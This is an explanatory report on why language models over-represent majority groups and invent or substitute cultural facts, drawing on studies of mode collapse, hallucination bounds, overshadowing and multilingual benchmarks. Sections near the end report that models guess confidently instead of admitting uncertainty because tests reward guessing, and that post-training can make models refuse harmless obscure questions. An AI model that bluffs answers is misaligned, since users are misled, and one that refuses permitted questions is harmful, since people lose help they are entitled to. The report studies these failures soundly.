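The mathematics in *Verbalized Sampling* connects such ratings to the exponent. A common form of post-training adjusts the model to earn high ratings but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. The strength of the penalty is β. If the rating consists of an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability, the best solution has this form:

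new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, which leaves the sharpening formula with g = 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.6, g is 2. If the developer halves β to 0.3, g rises to 3. Stories about a Hindu wedding and a Muslim wedding can be equally good answers to a request for a wedding story, so a slight preference for the familiar can determine which one the model produces.

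The measured α can't go directly into this formula to give a real chatbot's exponent, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. Developers also rarely publish β.

The formula sharpens individual answers, but the calculation for 80%, 14% and 6% treats each religion as a single answer. If the 80% of Hindu stories consisted of 80 different stories with a probability of 1% each, and the 14% of Muslim stories consisted of only two with 7% each, the two Muslim stories together would outweigh all 80 Hindu ones at g = 2. A majority with many different kinds of story could therefore lose share to a minority that the training text always depicts in the same way.

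### Asking for several answers at once

The same paper proposes a remedy that needs no further training, called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several answers, such as five stories about a bear, and a probability for each. The reasoning is that the model favors the most typical reply to a request, which is a typical story when the user asks for one story but a varied set when the user asks for several with probabilities.

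The researchers tested this in 2025 on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They scored diversity out of 100, based on the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| "Tell another", repeatedly | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
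| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking repeatedly for another answer, which is close to what Seth and colleagues did, nearly doubled the diversity of jokes but added less than 4 points for stories. This may help explain why their requests did so little to reduce the predominance of General castes and Hindus. Human readers also found the stories from verbalized sampling modestly more varied, rating pairs of stories at 3.06 on a four-point scale of dissimilarity, against 2.74 with the ordinary request.

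These scores do not measure which groups appear. Five stories could differ in plot, setting and tone while every family in them is Hindu. Verbalized sampling may well help with religion and caste, but checking that requires a separate count of the groups in the stories.

Other research supports the idea that models retain more variety than they normally produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes models that can state how common each answer should be but fail to produce answers at those rates when asked for one at a time. The paper traces the failure to post-training and finds it in the models' token probabilities. According to a review of earlier work in *Sample What You Say* (2026), this concentration on one answer grows at every stage of post-training.

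### What the census cannot settle

Seth and colleagues compared the stories with India's population, but the winner-take-all hypothesis is about the training text. They argue that Wikipedia and similar sources contain substantial material by and about Indian Muslims, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why Muslims are almost absent from the stories. That material may still be a small share of the text most relevant to the request. If 98% of the English stories about weddings in Rajasthan are about Hindus, a model could write about Hindus almost every time just by reproducing that proportion.

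The caste results show even more clearly that the population is a poor stand-in for the training text. Seth and colleagues' national figures put the General castes and the Other Backward Classes at roughly a third of Indians each, so sharpening those shares would not give the General castes nearly all of the stories. The training text, or the examples and ratings in post-training, probably already favoured the General castes, and sharpening may then have enlarged their lead. The population shares are also uncertain, because India's ordinary 2011 census counted Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but not Other Backward Classes. This uncertainty could change the gaps by some points, but is very unlikely to change them by 57.

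A direct test would need a model with public training text. Researchers could count how often each group appears in relevant passages of that text, then in stories the model writes before post-training, and again in stories it writes afterwards. If the majority's share rose mainly between the first two counts, pretraining or the sampling method would be responsible. A rise mainly between the last two would point to post-training.

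Further training can reduce this concentration. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested four small models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, measuring how often two independent answers to the same question matched. On three social surveys, answers from three of the models initially matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those from human respondents. After further training on enough real responses, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some of the models were initially more varied than people, and training brought them closer to the human level too.

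This suggests that the right examples late in training can correct the proportions, if the developer has them. It doesn't show that a broader pretraining corpus would have the same effect, or that the correction would last through later training on ratings. The measure can also understate the loss of a minority. When sharpening at g = 2 cuts the two smaller groups in the earlier example from 20% of the stories to 3.5%, the rate at which two stories share a religion rises only 1.4-fold, because most pairs already matched.

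### Evidence from other models

The Indian stories came from a single model, prompted only in English. The closest large study of several models is *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), which extends the finding to other developers' models but not to newer ones. The researchers collected 500,000 short stories in 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts described students, workers, friends, siblings and couples in the United States without giving anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. The researchers estimated the characters' race from their first names, using the records of 27 million Florida voters.

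All five models depicted minority groups less often than their share of the population would predict. Fewer than 3% of the stories about romantic partners depicted a couple other than a man and a woman, according to the extract in HackerNoon's *The Omission Bias in LMs Is Worse Than You Think*. Couples of two women typically appeared at 0.28 times their share of the population, and couples of two non-binary people at 0.04 times. Names strongly associated with Native Americans or Pacific Islanders hardly appeared at all. First names are a rough guide to race, especially for these two groups, because many of their members have names that are common among other Americans.

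Newer models show a similar concentration in gender. Researchers at the University of Washington (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continue a story about a talking animal. Of 23,800 replies, 57% gave the animal no gender, 41% made it male and 2% made it female, so about 95% of the animals given a gender were male. Changing the temperature made little difference, as one would expect if the concentration is already in the learned probabilities.

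People who completed the same story also made every kind of animal male more often than female. The models added a large share of gender-neutral characters. The study's senior author, Melanie Walsh, suspects this is due to developers' efforts to avoid gender bias. If she is right, those efforts nearly eliminated female characters.

Characters' names show the same pattern. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. Favourites such as Elara are much more common in model output than in human writing, so their frequency can't be explained simply by a majority in the training text. The paper cites earlier research that traced one recurring combination, a character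 called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model. Post-training examples can evidently create a favourite even if raters don't prefer it.

The study also tested several remedies. A list of banned names made the models settle on new favourites and more than halved the share of their names that appear in civil registers. As with the invented castes, pressure to avoid the usual answer led to names that may not exist. Verbalized sampling worked much better. When a model first wrote a story with blanks and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities, repetition fell by 89% on average.

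Models can also over-represent a social minority. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, compared 36,000 fictional patients from OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with American disease statistics. Across 18 conditions, the median over-representation of Black patients was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, while White patients were more often under-represented. Medical texts that repeatedly link certain diseases with Black patients might explain this, as might training intended to increase diversity.

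*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent models, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. Nearly all of them concentrated their answers on one option in several tasks about social identity. Most also preferred the option labelled C, regardless of its content. Concentrated output is well documented in newer models, but these studies don't establish that the favoured option is usually the largest group in the data. They measured gender, names and race, so they don't show whether current models still treat caste and Indian religions as GPT-4 Turbo did.

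### Whether stories should match the population

Even a perfect census would not determine how often each group should appear. Under proportional sampling, a community that makes up 0.1% of a state would appear in one story in a thousand, so almost no user would see it. A teacher introducing Indian weddings might prefer one example from each major tradition. Someone who asks for a typical wedding can reasonably expect the most common kind, and a single story cannot represent every group in proportion to its size.

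The result for caste depends less than the result for religion on whether the standard is proportional or equal representation. A Hindu wedding is a reasonable answer to a request for a typical Indian wedding. But the General castes are only about a third of Indians, so neither standard would give them most of the stories.

Raising a group's share can also spread stereotypes about it. *More of the Same* (2026) examines how models describe people of different genders in biographies across occupations. It reports that word choice still differed by gender, often in stereotyped ways, and warns that simply depicting a group more often may multiply such descriptions. Similarly, when requests for variety brought more tribal characters into the stories from Odisha, those about death often portrayed it in tribal culture as a celebration close to nature, with music and dance.

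## Why gaps in cultural knowledge are filled with invented facts

Some of the castes in GPT-4 Turbo's Indian stories had names that nobody could trace. The best-developed explanation is that pretraining on text full of rare facts produces a predictable share of false statements, even if every sentence in the text is true, and that later training often rewards a model for guessing. A tendency to favour majorities doesn't explain the untraceable names, since a model with that tendency could leave out a caste's name.

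### The long tail of rarely mentioned facts

In web text, a few facts appear extremely often and most appear only a handful of times. Researchers call the rare ones long-tail knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on the subject and treats culture as one of the main areas of long-tail knowledge, alongside small languages, specialist fields, and very recent or long-past events. In one test it cites, models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on events in regions with less online text, including sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia.

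A model learns little about a rite from a single document, and further training on other text can undo it. Rare names are also harder to write. Common English words are usually single tokens, but an unfamiliar name may consist of five or six fragments, and the model has to produce every one correctly. If it had an 80% chance of getting each of five fragments right, it would write the whole name correctly only 33% of the time. The wrong fragments would still look like a name when joined. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before picking one, to keep the text coherent. Badhe and colleagues point out that the correct token for a rare fact may be among those discarded.

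### Why writing true statements is as hard as recognising them

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn.

The paper explains such errors by comparing two tasks: producing statements and judging whether a statement is valid. In the judging task, half of the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text. The other half are false statements picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues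 prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

The ratio of valid to false statements is small for most factual questions. For example, a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of genuine text that lie above the threshold.

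The proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes. The judge accepts a false statement only if its probability is above the threshold, which means the model is fairly likely to write it. The judge rejects a valid statement only if its probability is at or below the threshold. If much genuine text falls there, a well-calibrated model must place about as much of its own output there too. The valid statements there are few and each has a tiny probability, so they can account for very little of that output, and the rest must be false. Either mistake therefore implies that the model writes falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the judging test.

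Calibration matters here because a model can avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only repeating true documents word for word. But such models are bad at predicting new text, and pretraining rewards good predictions. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the predictions, so training tends to make δ small. This is consistent with OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

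### The share of facts mentioned once

Judging whether something is correct is easy when there is a rule to learn, as with spelling, but very hard when there isn't. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary if it is effectively random and can't be inferred from other facts. Many ritual details are nearly arbitrary, such as the title of the person who leads a rite or the day a particular village holds it. A model that has never seen such a detail can only guess.

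The remaining problem is to estimate how much the training text left out. Alan Turing devised a method for this, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings in a forest, and 30 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is then about 30%. The corresponding figure for a training text is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of times the text states facts of that kind.

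Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to prove a lower limit on hallucination. The 2025 paper extends their result to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. With N statements in the training text, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

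If the questions have different numbers of wrong answers, the floor depends on the smallest number. The paper also describes a calibrated learning method whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the lowest error rate such a model can achieve is close to the floor.

Compare a well-documented festival with the rites of a small community:

| | Festival | Small community's rites |
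|---|---|---|
| Statements in the training text | 100,000 | 500 |
| Facts stated exactly once | 5,000 | 300 |
| Singleton rate | 5% | 60% |

By this estimate, a model that has only been pretrained would get wrong at least about 5% of facts about the festival and 60% of those about the rites. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured singleton rates for real festivals or rites.

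The singleton rate is a share of all statements, including repeats. If 500 well-known facts accounted for the other 95,000 statements about the festival, 91% of the distinct facts would appear only once, but the singleton rate would be 5%. The error rate likewise applies when people ask about each fact roughly as often as the text mentions it. Someone who asks only about obscure details of a famous festival can expect an error rate far above 5%.

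The theorem guarantees nothing for numbers this small, because with 500 statements the term containing √N is greater than 3 and the guaranteed minimum is far below zero. A kind of fact with a singleton rate of 60% needs about 26,000 statements before the minimum rises above zero, and one with a rate of 5% needs nearly 7 million. The constants in the proof are cautious, so the singleton rate is still a reasonable estimate for smaller numbers, though not a guarantee. The estimate makes more sense for the rites of thousands of small communities taken together than for those of one.

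The estimate also assumes that a model can recall every fact it saw even once, so that errors come from facts it never saw. Real models forget many facts they saw only once, and they repeat falsehoods from their training text, so their error rates may be well above the estimated minimum. On the other hand, rites are less arbitrary than birthdays. A harvest rite usually follows the harvest, and neighbouring communities often share customs, so a model can sometimes guess correctly from such patterns.

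### Why the theory does not explain misquoted scripture

Thousands of web pages quote the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", so its singleton rate and the floor on errors are both practically zero. More generally, Kalai and Vempala's analysis gives no statistical reason for a pretrained model to hallucinate facts that usually appear more than once in the training text.

Kalai and Vempala discuss a similar case, references to academic articles. Models were notorious for inventing these, even though most articles appear in several places, including databases and the authors' web pages. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it learns. This possible limit is also a reason to let a model consult a database while it writes, even one that contains only facts from its training text.

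For religious material, the theory therefore predicts that models will invent facts mainly about obscure texts. A village preacher's sermon may survive on only one web page, and a minor jurist's ruling in only one digitised book. The singleton bound is a plausible explanation if a model makes up the contents of these texts, but a misquotation of the psalm must have another cause.

Kalai and colleagues list several other causes, including models that are badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the related reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. The two models probably had similar training text, so missing information does not explain the error. Similarly, a model could have stored the wording of a famous verse but mix up two translations as it writes.

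### When a frequent fact displaces a rarer one

Overshadowing also causes errors, and it can affect facts that are not especially rare. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, use the term for cases in which a frequent fact displaces a less frequent one that shares much of its wording. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen-Chat to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. They attribute this to "machine learning" outweighing "African".

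They measure the effect with two ratios. P is how often the training data state the frequent fact, divided by how often they state the rarer one. R is how often the model wrongly gives the frequent answer when asked about the rarer fact, divided by how often it correctly gives that answer when asked about the frequent fact.

Suppose a training text says 100 times that the eldest son lights the funeral pyre in community A and once that the youngest daughter does so in community B. P is then 100. If the model says "the eldest son" in 90% of its answers about community A and 45% of its answers about community B, R is 0.45 ÷ 0.90, or 0.5. The law is

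R = α log(P/P_c)

Here P_c is the ratio at which overshadowing begins, and α determines how quickly overshadowing grows. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. If R is 0.2 when one fact is 10 times as frequent as the other and 0.5 when it is 100 times as frequent, the law predicts 0.8 at 1,000 times. The law must fail at some point, since R could otherwise grow without limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the law by training models from scratch on artificial sentences built from randomly chosen tokens. This let them control exactly how often each statement appeared, with ratios between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. R rose in line with the logarithm of P, and also when the two statements shared more of their wording. For example, only the word "singer" separates the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" from others about famous North Koreans, and one model completed it with "Kim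 Jong Un".

The researchers then trained existing models of up to 13 billion parameters on made-up facts in ordinary language, such as facts about places, times and gender. The law they had fitted to the artificial sentences predicted the new rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. This is good evidence for the law under controlled conditions, but much weaker evidence for real cultural facts, because nobody can count every way a web corpus expresses them. Christmas may also appear far more than 100 times as often as a village feast.

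Overshadowing and the singleton bound have different implications for collecting more text. If a developer collected ten times as much text about both communities, fewer facts about community B would appear only once, but the ratio P would stay the same. Adding text only about community B would improve both. The experiments don't show, however, that the ratio is all that matters at every scale.

R also rose with model size, which the researchers attribute to larger models compressing information more. This seems to conflict with earlier work cited by Badhe and colleagues, in which larger models lost less of their long-tail knowledge. Both findings could be true, because R measures one kind of confusion, not how many rare facts a model stores. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained were also much smaller than today's leading models, so their results are weak evidence that overshadowing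 will be more common in the leading models.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, offer a simple account of how overshadowing starts. Suppose the statement that brand A's shoes are red is 1,000 times as common in the training text as the statement that brand B's are blue. A model that ignores the brand and always predicts red will be right 1,000 times out of 1,001. Learning to use the brand would improve its predictions very little, so training pushes the model only slightly towards learning it.

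The model may still hold the displaced fact. Liu and colleagues tested three models that had not been post-trained on PopQA, a set of factual questions that covers many little-known people and things. They compared how often a model answered correctly with how often the correct answer was among its most likely candidate answers.

| Model | Answered correctly | Correct answer among the candidates |
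|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 49% |

Each model's candidate answers included the correct one at least twice as often as the model gave it. Part of this gap is luck, because several guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer, especially if few answers are possible. But Zhang and colleagues also found signs of stored knowledge. Their software hid parts of a question to find words that had little effect on the model's answer, then lowered the probability of answers that the model would have given without those words. On their own test of overshadowed facts, this raised Llama 2 7B's score from 20.8% to 46.8% with no further training. The model could hardly have gained so much if it had stored none of the rarer facts.

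### The trade-off between accuracy and range

A model could avoid many inventions by writing only about what is well documented, but it would then leave out much of what is true. Kalai and colleagues summarise two theoretical studies of this trade-off, one by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan and the other by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas. In these studies, a learner receives more and more examples from a "language", meaning any set of valid texts, and must produce new valid text. The proofs show that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

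A language model can invent cultural facts when its training examples fit more than one rule. Suppose the training text names festivals in 30 villages, all on a river. These examples fit both the rule that every village has a festival and the rule that only riverside villages do. A model that writes only about riverside festivals makes none up, but it omits the hill festivals if every village has one. A model that also writes about hill festivals invents them if only riverside villages have festivals. More riverside examples can't show which rule is right. A list of hill villages without festivals would, but text rarely records what does not exist.

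Kalai and colleagues describe the failure to cover the full range as mode collapse. This links invention to the concentration on majorities, and attempts to reduce one may increase the other. When researchers banned the character names that models used most often in fiction, the models more often produced names that appear in no civil register. Requests for a wider variety of castes or rites could likewise produce more invented ones.

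The proofs don't establish how large the effect is in practice, or that current models are as good as the trade-off allows. GPT-4 Turbo wrote mostly about Hindus and the General castes and still invented names, so it fell short on both accuracy and range. The trade-off also applies only to models that have to go beyond their training examples. A model that looks up a list of real festivals, or writes that it can't name any more, can add range without inventing anything.

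### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

The singleton bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, in which case the bound may no longer hold. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable, since a simple system could answer from a database and a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training has also reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

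Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A model with a 10% chance of naming a funeral rite correctly can expect 0.1 points if it guesses and none if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below an answer judged fair despite containing invented facts.

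Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions of each test and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if c, the chance of being right, exceeds the threshold t, so answering raises the expected score only in that case. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, though the paper misprints it as 2. The 10% guess then has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6.

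| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Some human exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and, formerly, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the leading tests of general ability, not just to specialized hallucination tests, because developers compete mainly on the general ones. They also want the instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adapt its answers to it. If the penalty is hidden, the developer has to guess how cautious the model should be.

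The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the incentive's role in causing hallucinations is less certain. Kalai and colleagues show what the tests reward but not how far developers train for those rewards, and they don't report an experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less. The incentive is still likely to matter, because developers use test results to choose between versions of a model, and automatic rewards for correct answers in training often use the same right-or-wrong scoring.

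Badhe and colleagues report that post-training can also cause the opposite fault, making models hedge or refuse when a question is obscure but harmless. Liu and colleagues object that teaching a model to say "I don't know" hides the gap in its knowledge without filling it. That is true, but for someone preparing a funeral, an admitted gap is much safer than an invented rite. However, models will abstain most often on questions about the groups that the training text covers least. A chatbot that describes Diwali in detail but abstains on a small community's festival makes fewer errors, but leaves that community as poorly represented as before.

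### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models can't look anything up and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5, but the instructions don't state this penalty.

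The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. The rest are partly correct answers and abstentions. A rate of 81% means that the model gave wrong answers to 81% of those questions, not to 81% of all questions. The table includes the share of all questions that each model got wrong, calculated from the published scores.

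| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models had more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far, and it gets far fewer questions wrong than GPT-5 did. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

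Much of the progress therefore comes from greater knowledge rather than less guessing. The score also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.2 scores 67 when a wrong answer loses 1 point. With the same answers, it would score about 43 with a penalty of 3 and about −29 with a penalty of 9, which is worse than not answering at all. It might well abstain more often if the instructions stated those penalties.

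Other current models guess far less. Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, so wrong answers can make up at most 4% of all their responses. But a model can have a low rate without having much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has a rate of 8%, most likely because it doesn't answer a large share of the questions.

Guessing hasn't declined steadily from one model to the next. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in factual recall but 15th in avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 also answers more often when it is uncertain. In Anthropic's tests without access to documents, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, so its net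 score was slightly lower. These results support the view that guessing depends heavily on post-training, because if it depended only on gaps in knowledge, more knowledgeable models would guess less.

None of these figures is an error rate for culture or religion. The test covers subjects of economic importance, and few people who ask a chatbot about a wedding custom tell it to answer only if it is confident. A closer comparison is ECLeKTic, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Anthropic tested its models on a version in 12 languages. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, had the lowest share of wrong answers, 12.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's report. Even this set leaves out subjects with no Wikipedia article, which include many village rites.

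## When a question about one culture is answered from another

A model that lacks a local fact may invent one, or it may answer with something true of a more dominant culture. The Bauls, for example, are mystics and wandering singers of Bengal whose teaching draws on both Sufi Islam and Vaishnava Hinduism. A model asked what they believe might give a general account of Sufism. Much of that account would be true, and some of it would even fit the Bauls, but it would not describe their doctrine. *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge* (Hasan, Naswan and colleagues, 2026) mentions Baul doctrine as a subject on which a model answered confidently in globally familiar terms.

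### Bengali questions in two languages

Hasan and colleagues collected 717 questions about Bengali history, religion, geography, traditional medicine and the arts, mostly from local books, encyclopedias, Wikipedia, news reports and oral tradition. Translators put each question from Bangla, the Bengali language, into English without using software. Nine models from 2025 and 2026 then answered every question in both languages in their own words. The researchers instructed the models to answer only from the cultural context of a Bengali community, so any answer drawn from another culture went against the instructions.

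Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4, judged the answers. They decided whether an answer showed a gap in the model's knowledge, whether the model had declined to answer, and whether the answer followed a "globally dominant narrative". This last category is wider than substitution, because it also includes answers that turn a local custom into something general or explain it only in official terms. The substitution rate is

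substitution rate = (faulty answers that follow the dominant narrative) ÷ (all answers that show a knowledge gap)

A rate of 60% therefore means 60% of the answers with a gap, not 60% of all answers. The table gives the rates for six of the nine models.

| Model | Bangla, GPT judge | English, GPT judge | Bangla, Mistral judge | English, Mistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 43% | 52% | 69% |
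| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 62% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 61% | 57% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 67% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 77% | 65% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 71% | 79% | 80% |

All nine models had a higher substitution rate in English than in Bangla with both judges, although Llama's was less than one point higher with the Mistral judge. Multiplying each rate by the share of answers with a gap gives a rough estimate of how many of all answers were substitutions. With the GPT judge, the estimate for Claude Sonnet is about 11% in Bangla and about 27% in English. No model declined to answer in more than 8.4% of cases in either language, with either judge.

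Substitution occurred with widely known facts as well as obscure ones. Among GPT-5.4's faulty English answers, the GPT judge flagged it in 41% of those about widely known facts and 35% of those about rare ones. Rare facts may still produce more substitutions overall, because these are percentages of faulty answers, not of all answers.

### What the judges could see

One bilingual evaluator also read the Bangla answers from Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, and put the substitution rate at 63% for Claude Sonnet and 75% for GPT-5.4. Both rates were far above the GPT judge's, which had been higher for Claude Sonnet than for GPT-5.4. The GPT judge had been most lenient with GPT-5.4, which is also an OpenAI model.

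Across all answers, however, the human reader found the dominant narrative less often than the judges did, in 21% of Claude Sonnet's answers and 28% of GPT-5.4's, compared with 40% and 31% for the GPT judge. The reader's figures are consistent with applying the label only to faulty answers, since 33.8% of Claude Sonnet's answers were faulty and 63.2% of those is 21.4% of all its answers. The judges also applied the label to many answers they rated as sound. The human figures are probably the best estimates in the study, though they come from one reader and cover only Bangla.

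In a second round, Hasan and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer. In English, both judges found knowledge gaps more often than before for all nine models, although one would expect the passage to remove most of them. GPT-5.4's rate, as scored by the GPT judge, rose from 44% to 52%. Hasan and colleagues conclude that English questions pull models towards dominant narratives even when the models are given local evidence.

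A fault in the judging seems at least as likely. According to the paper, the judges received the evidence where applicable, but the printed instructions for these two decisions include only the question and the model's answer. A small model whose training did not include an obscure Bengali fact could easily mistake a correct answer for an invention. The same weakness affects the comparison between languages, because no person checked the English answers. Substitution was more common in English under both judges, which come from different developers, so the direction is believable, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

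### Facts about nine countries

By contrast, the earlier paper *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found that models often answer questions about a country more accurately in English than in the country's main language. It covered 1,760 facts about Japan, India, China, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, the United States and the United Kingdom. The test asked about each fact in four wordings in each of seven languages, for a total of 49,280 multiple-choice questions. The questions asked for the year a war began, a leader's year of birth, or the region where a national park or UNESCO site lies.

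GPT-4, now long out of date, was the best of the eight main models. The table gives its accuracy in six of the languages, averaged over all nine countries. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Language | UNESCO sites | National parks | Wars | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 97% | 74% | 62% |
| Spanish | 96% | 94% | 69% | 63% |
| Russian | 92% | 90% | 68% | 56% |
| Japanese | 92% | 75% | 60% | 48% |
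| Hindi | 88% | 83% | 58% | 47% |
| Chinese | 81% | 60% | 59% | 48% |

Averaged over all the languages, GPT-4 correctly answered nearly 80% of the questions about India and China each, about the same as for the United States. The low scores in Hindi and Chinese therefore do not mean that it lacked information about those countries. Some models did better on questions about India, China and Japan than on those about Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Hindi, Chinese and Japanese.

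The wrong options were other regions of the same country, or years five to ten away from the right one, so none of the errors can be a substitution from another culture. The test measures whether a model can retrieve a fact when asked in a given language. Some of the lowest scores reflect a more basic failure to produce a usable answer. Llama 2 7B must usually have failed in this way on the Hindi questions about UNESCO sites, because it answered only 4% of them correctly, far below what guessing would achieve.

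### Why the language changes the answer

A language model stores facts as patterns learned from text, not in a table independent of language. If thousands of English pages connect a national park with its province and only a few Hindi pages do, a Hindi question about the park activates a weaker pattern. Only some knowledge carries over between languages. The park's name may also be written in another script and split into more tokens, which makes it harder for the model to recognise.

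In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open-weight models on 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. The results clearly show the influence of training languages. LLaMmlein 7B, trained on German, scored 46% in German and 36% to 39% in French, Italian, Spanish and Dutch. Minerva 7B, trained on Italian and English, scored 44% and 45% in those languages and 34% to 38% in the others. The margins of error are about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps.

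Translating a test can also lower scores. Tanwar and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate the names and answer options. Their human evaluators rated grammar, fluency and clarity, so a well-formed sentence could pass even if it used a park name that local people would not recognise.

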